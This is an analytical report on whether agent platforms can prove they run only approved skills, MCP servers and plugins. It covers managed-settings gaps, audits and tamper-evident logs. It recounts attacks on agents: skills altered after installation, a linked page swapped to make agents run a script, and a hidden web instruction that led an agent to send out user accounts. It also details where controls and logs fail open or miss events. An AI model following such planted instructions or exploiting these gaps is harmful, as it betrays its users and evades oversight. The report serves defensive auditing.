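Attackers already make skills malicious after a first inspection. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on the registry skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left them harmless until many people had installed them. Then they added instructions that made agents collect and send out passwords and keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, including repeat installs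 by the same user. A gate that compared digests would have refused the altered skills, because the attackers changed the skills themselves.

### A reviewed skill whose linked page changed

In *The Story of Skills*, published on 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security company AIR described how they bypassed digests. They had published a skill advertised as a way to build a landing page with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill contained no harmful code, but its instructions sent the agent to setup documentation on an outside website and said to treat that documentation as authoritative. AIR owned the website, though its address looked like the Stitch project's.

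At first, the link led to the real documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR replaced the page once enough people had installed the skill, and the new page contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. No file in the skill had changed, so every digest still matched.

AIR advertised its own upcoming skill marketplace in the report, so the report's claims need some checking. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) compared the report with the traces the experiment left on GitHub.

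| Claim | What supports it |
| - | - |
| The skill contained no harmful code and linked to a website that wasn't Google's | Hoppe read the file, which was still public in September 2026 |
| A repository with about 36,000 stars accepted the skill | AIR's account, and the pull request that Hoppe examined |
| Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill | AIR's account; The Hacker News agrees that the named scanners judge only the submitted package |
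| AIR later replaced the linked page | AIR's account |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR alone |
| AIR could have taken full control of those agents | AIR alone |

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* repeats the figure and says the researchers "obtained control" of more than 26,000 agents, but it cites AIR, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim. The weakness doesn't depend on the number. According to The Hacker News, Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh three weeks before AIR's report.

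Many skills depend on outside pages in this way. AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and counted 17,822 (12.5%) that refer to at least one outside source of instructions with no good reason to expect it to stay the same. The count is again AIR's own and depends on what AIR regarded as a good reason. Linked addresses also become harmful outside experiments. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the security company Manifold Security found example addresses in 349 skills that sent some visitors to scam pages.

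AIR's experiment is a problem for anyone who relies on a clean scan at admission or a digest check at load time. The load check would have passed the skill on both days, and an attestation that covered only the skill's files would also have contained the approved digest.

Supporters of run-time control reply that the platform should check actions as well as files. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* makes this case for a product that checks each agent action against a policy before the action takes effect. A rule against running downloaded scripts would have stopped AIR's script, regardless of what was on the page. But installing software is legitimate for a skill that needs Stitch. A policy that permits any installation might have let the script through, and a person asked to approve it might have noticed nothing odd. The rule has to specify both the package and its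 permitted source.

Defenders of admission control can also answer that any reviewer could have seen the dependence on an outside page. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that reviewers check every external address against the skill's stated purpose. Hoppe thinks a reader who didn't already know where Google hosts Stitch could not have noticed the wrong address, but that seems too pessimistic for a reviewer whose job includes looking it up. Still, even the correct page can change after the review, so checking the address isn't enough.

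A stricter rule would bar any skill that takes instructions from outside pages unless reviewers copy those pages into the skill's folder, where the digest covers them. The copies would go out of date and somebody would have to update them, but that seems acceptable for setup instructions, which can lead an agent to install software.

The downloaded script clearly counts as part of the component because the agent ran it, so *R* ⊆ *A* was false from that moment, even though the skill itself matched its approval. The documentation page is harder to classify. It worked like the skill's own instructions, but agents also read web pages for information, and nobody can approve the whole web. Reviewers can reasonably require approval for pages that a component tells the agent to obey. The model may also obey pages it was only meant to read for information, so the limits on actions are still necessary.

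### Remote servers

The user of a remote server can't hash the program it runs, because the user never receives the program's bytes, only its answers. The operator could send a digest along with the answer, but a server running different code could send the same digest. Publishing the source code doesn't help much either, because the user still can't tell whether the operator runs that code.

The platform can at least check that it has reached the domain that reviewers approved, because an encrypted connection normally includes a certificate for the server's domain. This check detects a server at a different domain, but not new software at the same domain or an operator who forwards requests to another company.

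The platform can also compute a digest of the tool descriptions. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP itself has no way to pin these descriptions, so a server that passed an audit may later behave quite differently. According to *MCP-38*, MCP clients in March 2026 didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes a separate program, MCP-Scan, which inspects a client's configuration before use and can hold tools to pinned descriptions. To catch a change during a session, the gate itself would have to compare the digest with the approved one each time the server supplies a list of tools.

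The digest should cover every tool's full definition, including the notes on each input field. *MCPThreatHive* explains that attackers can hide instructions in those notes, sometimes using invisible characters. A reviewer rereading the text might miss such a change, but it would change the digest. To avoid false alarms, the gate should sort the tools by name and write their fields in a fixed order before it computes the digest.

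Suppose "invoice-check" uses a remote tool that converts currencies, and the operator updates the tool's program to keep a copy of every amount it receives. The tool's name, description, inputs and answers stay the same. The address and digest still match, and repeated test calls return the right results, so nothing that reaches the user's machine reveals the change.

Only the operator can supply better evidence. An attestation tied to the connection could show which program the server loaded, if the operator has suitable hardware and someone outside can examine the program. A contract is easier for the operator to provide, and can require notice before each change, a fixed version for an agreed period and access for an auditor. It gives the company a remedy after a breach, but doesn't reveal that a breach has happened. If the operator publishes the program, the company can instead run its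 own copy and treat it like any other local component. That won't work for a service whose value lies in the operator's own data.

Remote servers are therefore the strongest argument for the view that proof must come from outside the platform, since a customer cannot establish from its own logs or gates which program answered. Supporters of run-time checks reply that a company can limit the damage without knowing the program. For instance, the platform could send the currency tool only an amount and two currency codes, withholding the supplier's name and bank details. This is good practice and works with operators who would never agree to attestation, but the company still doesn't know which version of the program is running.

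### What would settle the question

For local files, a test can mostly settle whether the approval still applies. Someone approves a harmless component on a test machine, then makes harmless changes one at a time to a word in the instructions, a setting, a library and the file that the launch command starts. After each change, the platform should refuse to run the component until reviewers approve the new version. A platform that identifies components by label will miss all four changes, and one that compares only the launch command will miss at least the changes to the library and the file. If the platform refuses every time, and the component can't fetch instructions or code from elsewhere, the approval covers what runs. The first two views then differ only on where to make the comparison.

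A customer cannot test whether a remote service still runs the same program as when it was approved, because the program can change without altering anything the customer sees. To verify this, the customer needs attestation from the operator or has to run the server itself. Without either, the customer should record that it approved an operator, an address and a list of tool descriptions, and should not claim that it approved the program.

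## Whether the restriction holds on every route and when something fails

An exact record of what reviewers approved has no effect in a session that never receives it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* warns against keeping a tool registry "as a static document rather than an enforced control", because agents can then call unapproved tools directly.

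The design AWS recommends adds several controls to the list. Agents reach tools only through a gateway, a shared entry point for tool calls. Once an administrator adds a tool to the gateway, any agent that can reach the gateway can call it, so a policy layer has to refuse every call that no rule permits. Network limits have to stop agents from connecting to other servers. An automated check also looks for agents whose configuration names a tool outside the registry.

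AWS describes a list of approved MCP servers for code editors. Each client fetches the list at startup and then typically every 24 hours, blocks unlisted servers, and shuts down any that an administrator has removed. A developer might therefore keep using a removed server for up to a day.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* ranks companies on five levels of maturity. At the second level, teams keep a shared list, "but enforcement depends on reviewer discipline". At the third, they have a version-controlled registry with permissions and expiry dates, but they don't refuse calls by default until the fourth. AWS has an interest in this ranking because it sells the gateway and the policy layer, but the distinction between listing tools and refusing unlisted ones is sound.

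### Design and operation

Accountants make a similar distinction when they audit software companies. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives customers its opinion on a company's security controls. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) explains that the report covers whether the controls are well designed, and that a Type 2 report also covers whether they operate over time as the company says. Auditors test operation by random sampling across a defined period, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. For example, an auditor quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance samples former employees and confirms that the company revoked each one's access.

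For an agent platform, an auditor preparing a Type 1 report might confirm that the company has deployed a policy allowing only approved MCP servers. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might sample 25 sessions from the past six months and check which servers each one loaded. Suppose 2% of the sessions ran on a surface that the policy doesn't reach. A random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), and the auditor would report no exceptions in good faith. The auditor could avoid this by sampling each surface separately.

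Customers should also check which surfaces the report covers. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the auditor's opinion covers both the controls and the fairness of the company's description of its system. If that description mentions only the terminal, the report provides no evidence about cloud sessions. It also helps to know who chose the auditor and why, since audit firms' business arrangements with SOC 2 tool providers carry ethical risks. The AICPA, which sets the standards for these reports, points audit firms to guidance on those risks in *System and Organization Controls*.

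### NIST's methods and the allow-by-exception control

The US standards agency NIST publishes procedures for assessing security controls in SP 800-53A, which Pillitteri describes as easy to tailor to an organisation's needs. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the three methods from SP 800-53A to contractors that hold sensitive government information. Assessors examine documents, settings and records, interview the people responsible, and test mechanisms by exercising them under specified conditions and comparing their actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

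The control closest to *R* ⊆ *A* is CM-7(5), "allow by exception". An organisation must identify the programs that may run, refuse all others by default, and regularly review the list, according to the control text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*. It can authorise only specific versions or sources. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires a review at least quarterly or when there is a change, according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*.

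The three methods would produce different evidence about each part:

| Part of CM-7(5) | Examine | Interview | Test |
| - | - | - | - |
| Identify what may run | The approved set, with versions and digests | Reviewers, about how a component gets onto the list | Pick components from machines in use and look for each one in the approved set |
| Refuse everything else | The policy that a session reports as active | Administrators, about who can change or suspend it | Try to load a harmless component that nobody approved |
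| Review the list | Dates and results of past reviews | Teams, about which components they still need | Withdraw one approval and time how long the component stays usable |

Ross and Pillitteri let assessors choose which methods to use and how many. An assessor could therefore read the policy and speak to an administrator without ever trying an unapproved component. A customer who receives a favourable assessment should ask which methods the assessor used for the second part, because even a well-written policy can fail to be applied to a session.

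For a related requirement on who may change a system, Ross and Pillitteri ask separately whether the restrictions are documented, approved and enforced. If an assessor can't get enough information to decide, the finding is "other than satisfied", so a company can't pass just because nobody found a problem. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) also warns that assessments aren't about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits".

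NIST wrote CM-7(5) for ordinary software, and its text refers to "programs". An assessor who reads that literally might include a skill's script but leave out its written instructions. NIST is preparing versions of its controls for AI systems, and its August 2025 *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the planned uses. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on an outline for predictive AI. Until an agent version is final, the company and its assessor should agree in writing that "program" means every kind of component.

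### Which surfaces receive Claude Code's policy

Claude Code is a good case for applying these methods because Anthropic documents in detail where a company's policy applies and what happens when something goes wrong. The policy consists of "managed settings", which override the developer's own settings except in a few cases where a stricter personal value still counts. A company can store the policy on each device, through device-management software or as a file in a system folder. It can also enter the policy in Anthropic's admin console, and Claude Code fetches it from Anthropic's servers.

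According to Anthropic's guide to managed settings, as it stood in November 2026, whether the restriction holds depends on the surface. In this table, Cowork is a part of the Claude desktop app that runs its sessions on Claude Code.

| Surface | Device policy | Server-managed policy |
| - | - | - |
| Terminal, VS Code and JetBrains extensions, desktop app's Code tab, programs built with the Agent SDK | Yes | Yes |
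| Cloud session on Anthropic's machines | No | Yes |
| Cloud session on the company's own machines | Only a file in the machine's image | Yes |
| Cowork on the user's computer | Yes | No |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine | No | No |
| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | No | No |

Claude Tag, another product that runs in cloud sessions, doesn't receive the server-managed policy either and has its own admin settings. When it runs on a company's own machines, it still reads the file in the image.

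When an administrator requires the full virtual machine to isolate Cowork more strictly, the isolation also keeps out the device's policy, which the company's reviewers wrote for its laptops. The virtual machine may limit the damage an unapproved MCP server can do, but the company's allowlist won't block it. Anthropic's website still checks any plugin marketplace that a Cowork user adds from a code repository against the company's lists, and the desktop app can pass its own settings to Claude Code, but neither applies the device's policy.

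A session on a supported surface can also miss the server-managed policy because of how it signs in. Anthropic's page on server-managed settings gives the example of an automated build job that uses an API key from the Claude Console. That key belongs to a separate organisation from the company's Claude account, so the company's policy doesn't reach the job. Sessions set to use another cloud provider or another API address don't fetch the policy either. In each case, the company can put a policy file on the machine instead.

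Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who uses a different program to call the same model. To cover that case, the company needs network controls or a rule about which programs staff may install.

### Why Anthropic rates device policy as stronger

Anthropic recommends device policy for company-managed machines because the operating system can protect the settings from the user. Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The program on the developer's computer must fetch and apply these settings, and a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights.

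A developer with administrator rights can edit the device policy, so device-management software can redeploy it on a schedule. On Windows, Claude Code can also read a policy from a user-editable part of the registry, but it ignores that policy when an administrator has set one. If a session's status names the user-editable registry as the source, an auditor can conclude that no administrator's policy is in force in that session.

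The server-managed policy is harder to change permanently. Claude Code keeps a copy on the device, and a developer's edit to that copy lasts only until the next successful fetch. Changes made in the admin console also produce audit events that reference the old and new values. A company can use a hook to log edits to local settings files, but the hook can't block a change to the managed policy.

Device policy doesn't reach cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines, so Anthropic advises companies whose developers use these sessions to configure server-managed settings as well. The developers' laptops then receive both the device policy and the server-managed settings.

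### Two policies on one laptop

By default, Claude Code applies one policy source and ignores most of what the others contain. It checks the server-managed policy first, then the policy from device-management software, then the policy files. It uses the first source that has at least one policy setting, even if that setting has nothing to do with components.

Suppose a security team installs a settings file on every laptop to limit plugin marketplaces and stop the agent from reading certain folders. Later, an administrator sets a default model in Anthropic's console. Because the server-managed policy now contains a setting, Claude Code uses that policy instead of the file and stops applying both restrictions. It shows no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. An auditor who examines only the file would find nothing wrong, because the file hasn't changed.

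This means that on a laptop with both policies, the one that Anthropic considers weaker normally replaces the stronger one.

Some restrictions are exceptions, including the list of denied MCP servers and several sandbox limits. Claude Code reads these from every source that an administrator controls. For denied servers, this requires version 2.1.273 or later, so the same file could block a server on one laptop but not on another with an older version.

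A company can change the default to "merge", which applies all the administrators' sources together, but only in its highest-ranked source, since a lower one can't opt itself in. Anthropic advises merging only if administrators control every lower source, because Claude Code also adds the permissions and hooks from those sources. This is a reasonable argument for the default, since merging could permit something the company has since banned if a forgotten file on a few laptops still allowed it.

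Keeping a complete copy of the policy in both places seems safest, because the device copy still applies if a session skips the fetch. However, somebody has to update both copies together. If the copies differ, a developer's restrictions will depend on whether the last fetch worked.

### A lock without a list

Restricting which MCP servers Claude Code can use takes two settings. The first is a list of allowed servers, but developers can add their own entries to it. The second, "allowManagedMcpServersOnly", makes Claude Code use only the company's list.

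If an administrator turns on the lock and no administrator's source contains an allowlist, Claude Code loads every server that isn't on the denied list, unless the application that launched it supplies one. Because the setting's name suggests the opposite, an auditor who saw that the lock was on could wrongly conclude that the company had restricted its servers.

This behaviour may make gradual rollouts easier. If the lock reached the laptops a day before the list, blocking every server would interrupt anyone who relied on one. But during that day, the lock does not establish *R* ⊆ *A*. A company that needs the restriction should deploy both settings together and check that a harmless server that isn't on the list is blocked.

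If two sources each contain a list, the higher-ranked list replaces the other. A list in the admin console could therefore block servers that the device policy allows, or allow servers that the security team left out.

### When Claude Code can't get the policy

Claude Code fetches the server-managed policy at startup and checks for updates every hour. When a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy before opening the session. On any other first launch, it opens the session while the fetch continues, so the session briefly runs without the restrictions. If the fetch fails and there is no saved copy, the session continues without the server-managed policy. Claude Code warns the user in interactive sessions, and any device policy still applies.

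After the first successful fetch, Claude Code applies the saved copy as soon as it starts and keeps applying it through network failures. The exposure is therefore small on a laptop used every day, but greater on a build machine that starts from a clean image, because every run there may be a first launch. Including a policy file in the image would solve this.

A company can close the gap with the "forceRemoteSettingsRefresh" setting, which makes Claude Code exit if it can't get a fresh policy. Once Anthropic's server has delivered the setting, Claude Code saves it and applies it at later starts. To cover the first launch, the company has to put the setting in the device policy. The setting doesn't affect sessions that skip the fetch, such as those using another cloud provider, so they start without waiting for a policy.

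On some Team and Enterprise accounts, Anthropic can also require a company's settings to load before sessions start, whatever the company has chosen. Companies that use other cloud providers can deliver the policy through their own gateway. Claude Code then exits at startup if it can't reach the gateway, but a running session still continues if the hourly refresh fails.

Other failures have different results:

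| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
| - | - |
| The device policy isn't in valid JSON, the text format it requires | Refuses to start, even if another source has a valid policy |
| The operating system denies access to the policy file, and no other administrator's source has a policy | Starts without that policy and records the failure |
| A disk error prevents reading the file, and no other administrator's source has a policy | Exits |
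| The lock on permission rules has an unreadable value | Treats the lock as on |
| The list of denied permissions is unreadable | Also withholds the permissions that the same policy grants |
| The required minimum version is invalid | Ignores the requirement |

Several of these results depend on the Claude Code version. Before 2.1.283, one invalid value could make Claude Code drop nearly all the company's sandbox settings. A company can set a minimum version, which stops an outdated program from starting but doesn't end a session already running.

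### The reasons for permissive defaults

The main reason for failing open is availability. Anthropic warns that with the stricter setting, nobody can start Claude Code if their network can't reach Anthropic's server. A firewall change could therefore stop a whole programming department from starting it. Anthropic exempts the sign-in commands because otherwise a developer whose fetch failed due to an expired login couldn't sign in again to fix it.

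Exiting may disrupt developers less than it first appears to. Most sessions that fetch the policy from Anthropic also use Anthropic's models, so a developer who can't reach the server at all couldn't do much with the agent anyway. The choice matters more if the fetch fails briefly and the connection then recovers. With the permissive default, a new session could run without the server-managed policy until a later fetch succeeds, and the next scheduled fetch may be an hour away. With the stricter setting, the developer would have to restart Claude Code.

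For some settings, the strict way to handle an invalid value isn't obvious. Claude Code ignores an invalid value in the setting that disables all hooks. Failing closed by treating the value as "on" would also disable the company's own hooks, including its gate if the gate is a hook. Claude Code also ignores an invalid value in the setting that stops it from running when the sandbox is unavailable, so that a typo can't block every session in the company.

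Strict settings can break other products too. One managed setting makes Claude Code accept only the company's own permission rules, which removes Cowork's automatic approval to write to the user's working folder. If the session is set to ask before edits, Cowork can't show the prompt, so the agent can't save its work. The company has to add a rule that allows writes to that folder.

Gradual rollouts are another reason for flexible settings. Anthropic recommends confirming a policy on one machine before sending it to the rest, and companies can give different groups different device policies. Some developers will be under the new policy while others are still under the old one, which is much safer than discovering an error on every laptop at once. An auditor needs to know when each developer's policy changed, because a session that complied with the old policy may violate the new one.

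Anthropic also asks developers to approve certain server-managed changes in interactive sessions, including any new hook. If they reject the change, Claude Code exits. The prompt protects developers because hooks run commands on their computers, and someone who took over the company's admin account could otherwise run commands on every developer's computer. But a new hook doesn't take effect in an open session until the developer accepts it, so a hook meant to block unapproved components starts working at a different time for each developer.

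These are good reasons for a product that many kinds of companies use, but a company that has promised customers that it runs only approved components has less reason to accept the defaults. It can first put the full policy on its devices, so that a failed fetch matters little. It can then require a fresh server policy on machines where it needs to revoke approvals quickly.

### A matrix of sixty cells

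An auditor can use a coverage matrix to track whether the restriction holds for each combination of surface, component type and policy state. With five surfaces, four types and three states, the matrix has 60 cells. The auditor marks each cell as tested, documented only or unknown.

Take a company that has put the same complete policy on its devices and on Anthropic's servers, with a rule for each of four types: skills, hooks, MCP servers and plugins. In the first state, the policy arrives intact. In the second, Claude Code starts for the first time and can't fetch the server-managed policy. In the third, the policy is so damaged that Claude Code can't apply any of it. Before anyone runs a test, Anthropic's two guides support these marks, with the number of component types in brackets:

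| Surface | Policy intact | First fetch fails | Policy damaged |
| - | - | - | - |
| Terminal | Documented (4): policy applies | Documented (4): device copy applies | Documented (4): won't start |
| VS Code extension | Documented (4): policy applies | Documented (4): device copy applies | Documented (4): won't start |
| Cowork on the user's computer | Documented (4): device copy applies | Documented (4): device copy applies | Documented (4): won't start |
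| Cloud session on Anthropic's machines | Documented (4): server copy applies | Unknown (4) | Unknown (4) |
| Cowork on Anthropic's machines | Documented (4): no company policy, apart from a check on new plugin marketplaces | Documented (3): no company policy; unknown (1): plugins | Documented (3): no company policy; unknown (1): plugins |

Fifty cells are documented only, ten are unknown, and none is tested. Ten of the fifty documented cells describe remote Cowork sessions that don't receive the company's policy.

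The unknown cells for cloud sessions matter because those sessions have no device copy to fall back on. Claude Code generally continues when a first fetch fails, which would leave such a session without any company policy. The guides don't specify whether Anthropic's own cloud machines do the same. When nothing in a server-managed policy is valid, Claude Code keeps its saved copy, but a new cloud machine might not have one.

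"Documented only" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because documentation can be out of date. Anthropic's guide to managed settings says Enterprise customers can give each group its own server-managed configuration, but Anthropic's page on server-managed settings says such configurations "are not yet supported". A company that relies on a stricter policy for one group should sign in as a member of that group and check that the policy applies.

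The marks correspond roughly to NIST's methods, since an auditor can enter "documented only" after examining documents but must run a test to enter "tested". If a test takes ten minutes, all sixty would take ten hours, which is practical once but less so after every update. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) describes automated assessments that compare a system's desired state with its actual one, and a company could automate many of these tests that way. For a smaller assessment, NIST's basic level of coverage calls for a representative sample "by type and number within type", which would rule out testing one MCP server in the terminal and reporting the result for the whole platform.

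Results from the terminal would often hold for the editor, because both read the same sources, but clients can differ even under one allowlist. VS Code, for example, has additional rules for GitHub's list. An auditor with little time could test all four component types in the terminal and one in the editor, and mark the remaining editor cells as documented only.

The company can also shrink the matrix by having an owner of its Claude account turn off cloud sessions for the whole organisation. This would remove twelve cells, eight of them unknown, and is probably the best choice if few developers use those sessions.

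Admission control could make the matrix nearly unnecessary, but only if something limits every surface to loading components from a reviewed store. In Claude Code, the list of permitted plugin marketplaces is a managed setting, so it doesn't reach some of the sessions that other managed settings miss. The company would need a control outside the agent's settings, such as a network that blocks every other source, and would have to test it on each surface too.

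## Whether the platform's own records can prove it

Testing each surface shows how the gate behaved on the day of the test. For every other day, an auditor has to work from records, which the platform usually writes itself.

### The case for platform records

An outsider might see that a laptop contacted a mail server at 10:02. The platform's log can also show that the agent had loaded version 7 of "invoice-check", which digest the gate compared, the model's request and who approved an exception. Usually only the platform has all these details.

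In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) argues that a marketplace isn't ready to distribute agent extensions at scale unless its own records show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. Bouzoukas imagines a small finance team whose new invoice extension forwards a confidential attachment. When a supplier complains, the team can't tell which extension ran or what it sent, and the marketplace can't tell whether the publisher changed the extension after installation. Bouzoukas also wants marketplaces to keep the activity logs behind their published performance figures, so that independent reviewers can sample cases. But a marketplace knows only what it delivered, so the runtime would have to supply the record of what ran.

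Records of an agent's run can reveal what it was working on. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the records of coding agents' runs and asked which fault the agent had been working on. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but in at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

A platform's log can also be evidence against its operator. If it shows that the agent loaded an unapproved script, *R* ⊆ *A* is false, and the operator had little reason to invent that entry. It is harder to decide what to conclude from a log that shows no violations.

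### What a hash chain protects

Many designs for agent logs use a hash chain, in which each entry carries a hash that depends on every entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

A security chip uses the same rule to extend its register. Suppose a log has 600 records on Monday and an auditor saves h(600). On Friday, with 1,000 records in the log, the operator changes record 412. The change alters h(412) and every later value, so an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different h(600) and knows that someone has edited the earlier records.

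Without the saved value, the operator could recompute every hash from record 412 onwards to make a valid chain, and the auditor would have nothing to compare it with. Monday's value doesn't protect the 400 records added since then, so the auditor needs to save values often to limit how many records the operator can rewrite.

Someone can also delete entries from the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The log therefore can't reveal that its last 50 entries are missing unless another party holds the latest hash and the number of entries.

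*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, implements this in software. Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking function recomputes the chain and reports the first break and whether it is a missing number or an altered row. Another function returns the latest hash, which the operator can place in a transparency log or in storage that nobody can overwrite. The system can also erase old personal data without breaking the chain, because the hashes are computed from digests of the data, not from the encrypted data itself.

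The idea is much older than AI agents. *EmLog* (2017) describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey in which the logging device and a trusted verifier share an initial key, and the device derives a new key for each entry. Bellare and Yee formalised the aim as forward integrity, which means someone who steals the current key can't alter earlier entries. This protects well against an intruder who breaks in after logging has begun, but much less against an operator who has controlled the log from the beginning and may have kept the initial key.

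### Omissions and false entries

A chain protects entries after the platform writes them. It can't show that the platform left out an event or wrote a false entry.

Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal" because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

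Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model requests three, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but its saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the program. Heavy use could also cause losses, which is why *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether a log stays complete under load as well as whether anyone can alter it.

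Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, then asked models and people whether the records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. People did worse, with majority votes of three readers flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

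There is also a short proof that such a log can't be enough. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers an auditor who reads only records that the audited party writes. Applied to *R* ⊆ *A*, the argument goes as follows:

1. In one possible history, the agent ran only approved components.
2. In another, it also ran an unapproved script, and the operator left that run out of the log.
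3. The auditor receives the same records in both cases.
4. A rule that answers "supported" would be wrong in the second case, so a reliable rule has to answer "undecidable".

Signatures, chains and saved hashes can't reveal an omitted event, because the omission affects none of them. A legal duty to keep logs doesn't solve this problem either. Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

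Supporters of run-time checks can reply that attesting a reviewed runtime makes omissions much harder, but few platforms can do this yet. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks with the help of a language model and found that thirteen keep no record an outsider could check. The other three keep append-only logs, but the runtime itself writes them.

### Metere's one-to-one criterion

Metere, whose manifest and gate control what a skill may do, also proposes a way to check the log against what actually changed. Someone records the state of a set of files or other objects before and after the agent runs. *D* is the collection of changes between the two snapshots, and *S* is the collection of irreversible actions that the log marks as approved and successfully executed. Each item in either collection consists of an operation and its target. The log passes if *D* = *S*, which means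 that every change has a matching record and every record has a matching change.

Suppose "invoice-check" runs on a folder of financial files, with these results:

| Action | Change in the snapshots | Record in the log |
| - | - | - |
| Overwrite the March summary | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a duplicate invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite the supplier list | Yes | No |
| Overwrite the exchange rates | No | Yes |

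The snapshots and the log both contain three actions, so an auditor who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. The supplier list changed without a record, which suggests that something bypassed the gate or that the log lost an entry. The log also records a change to the exchange rates that never happened. Somebody may have invented that record, or the action may have failed without the runtime detecting the failure.

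A single mistake could also produce the same table. If the gate approved a change to the exchange rates but the runtime overwrote the supplier list instead, one record would be missing and another would appear to be invented. The criterion detects all these faults but doesn't always identify which one occurred.

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs, using every combination of 10, 50 or 200 files, 2, 4 or 8 agents, and 5, 10 or 25 rounds. Each of the 27 combinations had 200 runs without a fault and 200 with each of four faults: a change outside the gate, an invented record, an action that silently failed and an action on the wrong target. The check raised no false alarms in the 5,400 clean runs and detected the fault in all of the other 21,600.

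Metere chose and injected the faults, and all four break the equation by definition, so the runs show only that the program applies the criterion correctly. They don't measure how often real platforms have other kinds of faults.

Metere lists several limits of this check. Like the gate, the check ignores content, so a log can pass if someone approved adding one line to a file and the agent added a different one. It can't detect an agent that reads data and sends it out by a route that neither the log nor the snapshots cover. If another person changes a file between the first snapshot and the agent's first action, the check wrongly attributes the change to the agent. An attacker's change can go unnoticed if it affects the same target as an approved action. Snapshots also miss a file that changes and then changes back.

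A bigger limit for showing *R* ⊆ *A* is that the criterion checks actions, not components. An unapproved skill could pass if it only read files, or if the gate approved and logged every change the skill made. A match makes the log more believable, but the auditor still has to compare the components in the log with the approved set.

The result is independent only if someone other than the operator takes the snapshots. Metere defines *D* as "what the runtime says happened to the world", so a runtime that falsifies its log could also alter the snapshots to match. If the invoice folder is on rented storage, the storage company could record the folder's state before and after the run. The operator would then have to persuade that company to falsify its records too.

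### Sources outside the platform

A second record must be made at a point that every relevant action has to pass through, by someone the audited party doesn't control. It can leave out the platform's other activity.

| Source | What it can record | What it misses |
| - | - | - |
| Operating-system sensor | Programs that start, files they open and connections they make on one machine | Other machines; code that runs inside an existing program |
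| Network proxy | Destinations, and the content of any traffic it can decrypt | Work that stays on the machine; traffic that takes another route |
| Credential issuer | Which account received access, to what and when | Components that need no credential; use of stolen credentials |
| Receiving service | Requests that arrived and what they changed | Requests to other services; often which component sent them |

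A sensor in the operating system can record what a script does after it starts, which a gate on tool calls misses. Zou, Guo and colleagues also object in *AgentKernel* (2026) that common governance layers run in the same process as the agent.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sensor that avoids this problem with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The sensor records each program the agent starts and any programs those start in turn. It also reads the agent's traffic with the model by attaching to the machine's encryption library, where the text is still readable. It links the model's replies to later events by timing, by which program started which, and by matching file names or commands. AgentSight slowed three Claude Code tasks by an average of 2.9%.

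In one test, an instruction hidden on a web page made the agent send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the agent's first visit to the page through the final transfer, and reduced them to 37 for analysis. The platform's own log might have shown only a successful command.

AgentSight also has blind spots. It collects events only from the agent and the programs descended from it, so it could miss a script that the agent gets an unrelated background service to start. It could also miss traffic from a program that uses an encryption library it doesn't monitor. Opening a skill's instruction file looks like opening any other document, although the captured model traffic may show whether the text reached the model. An administrator can also turn the sensor off. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a way to detect deleted or forged entries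 in operating-system logs, even if an attacker later takes over the machine, but the method can't recover events that happened while logging was off.

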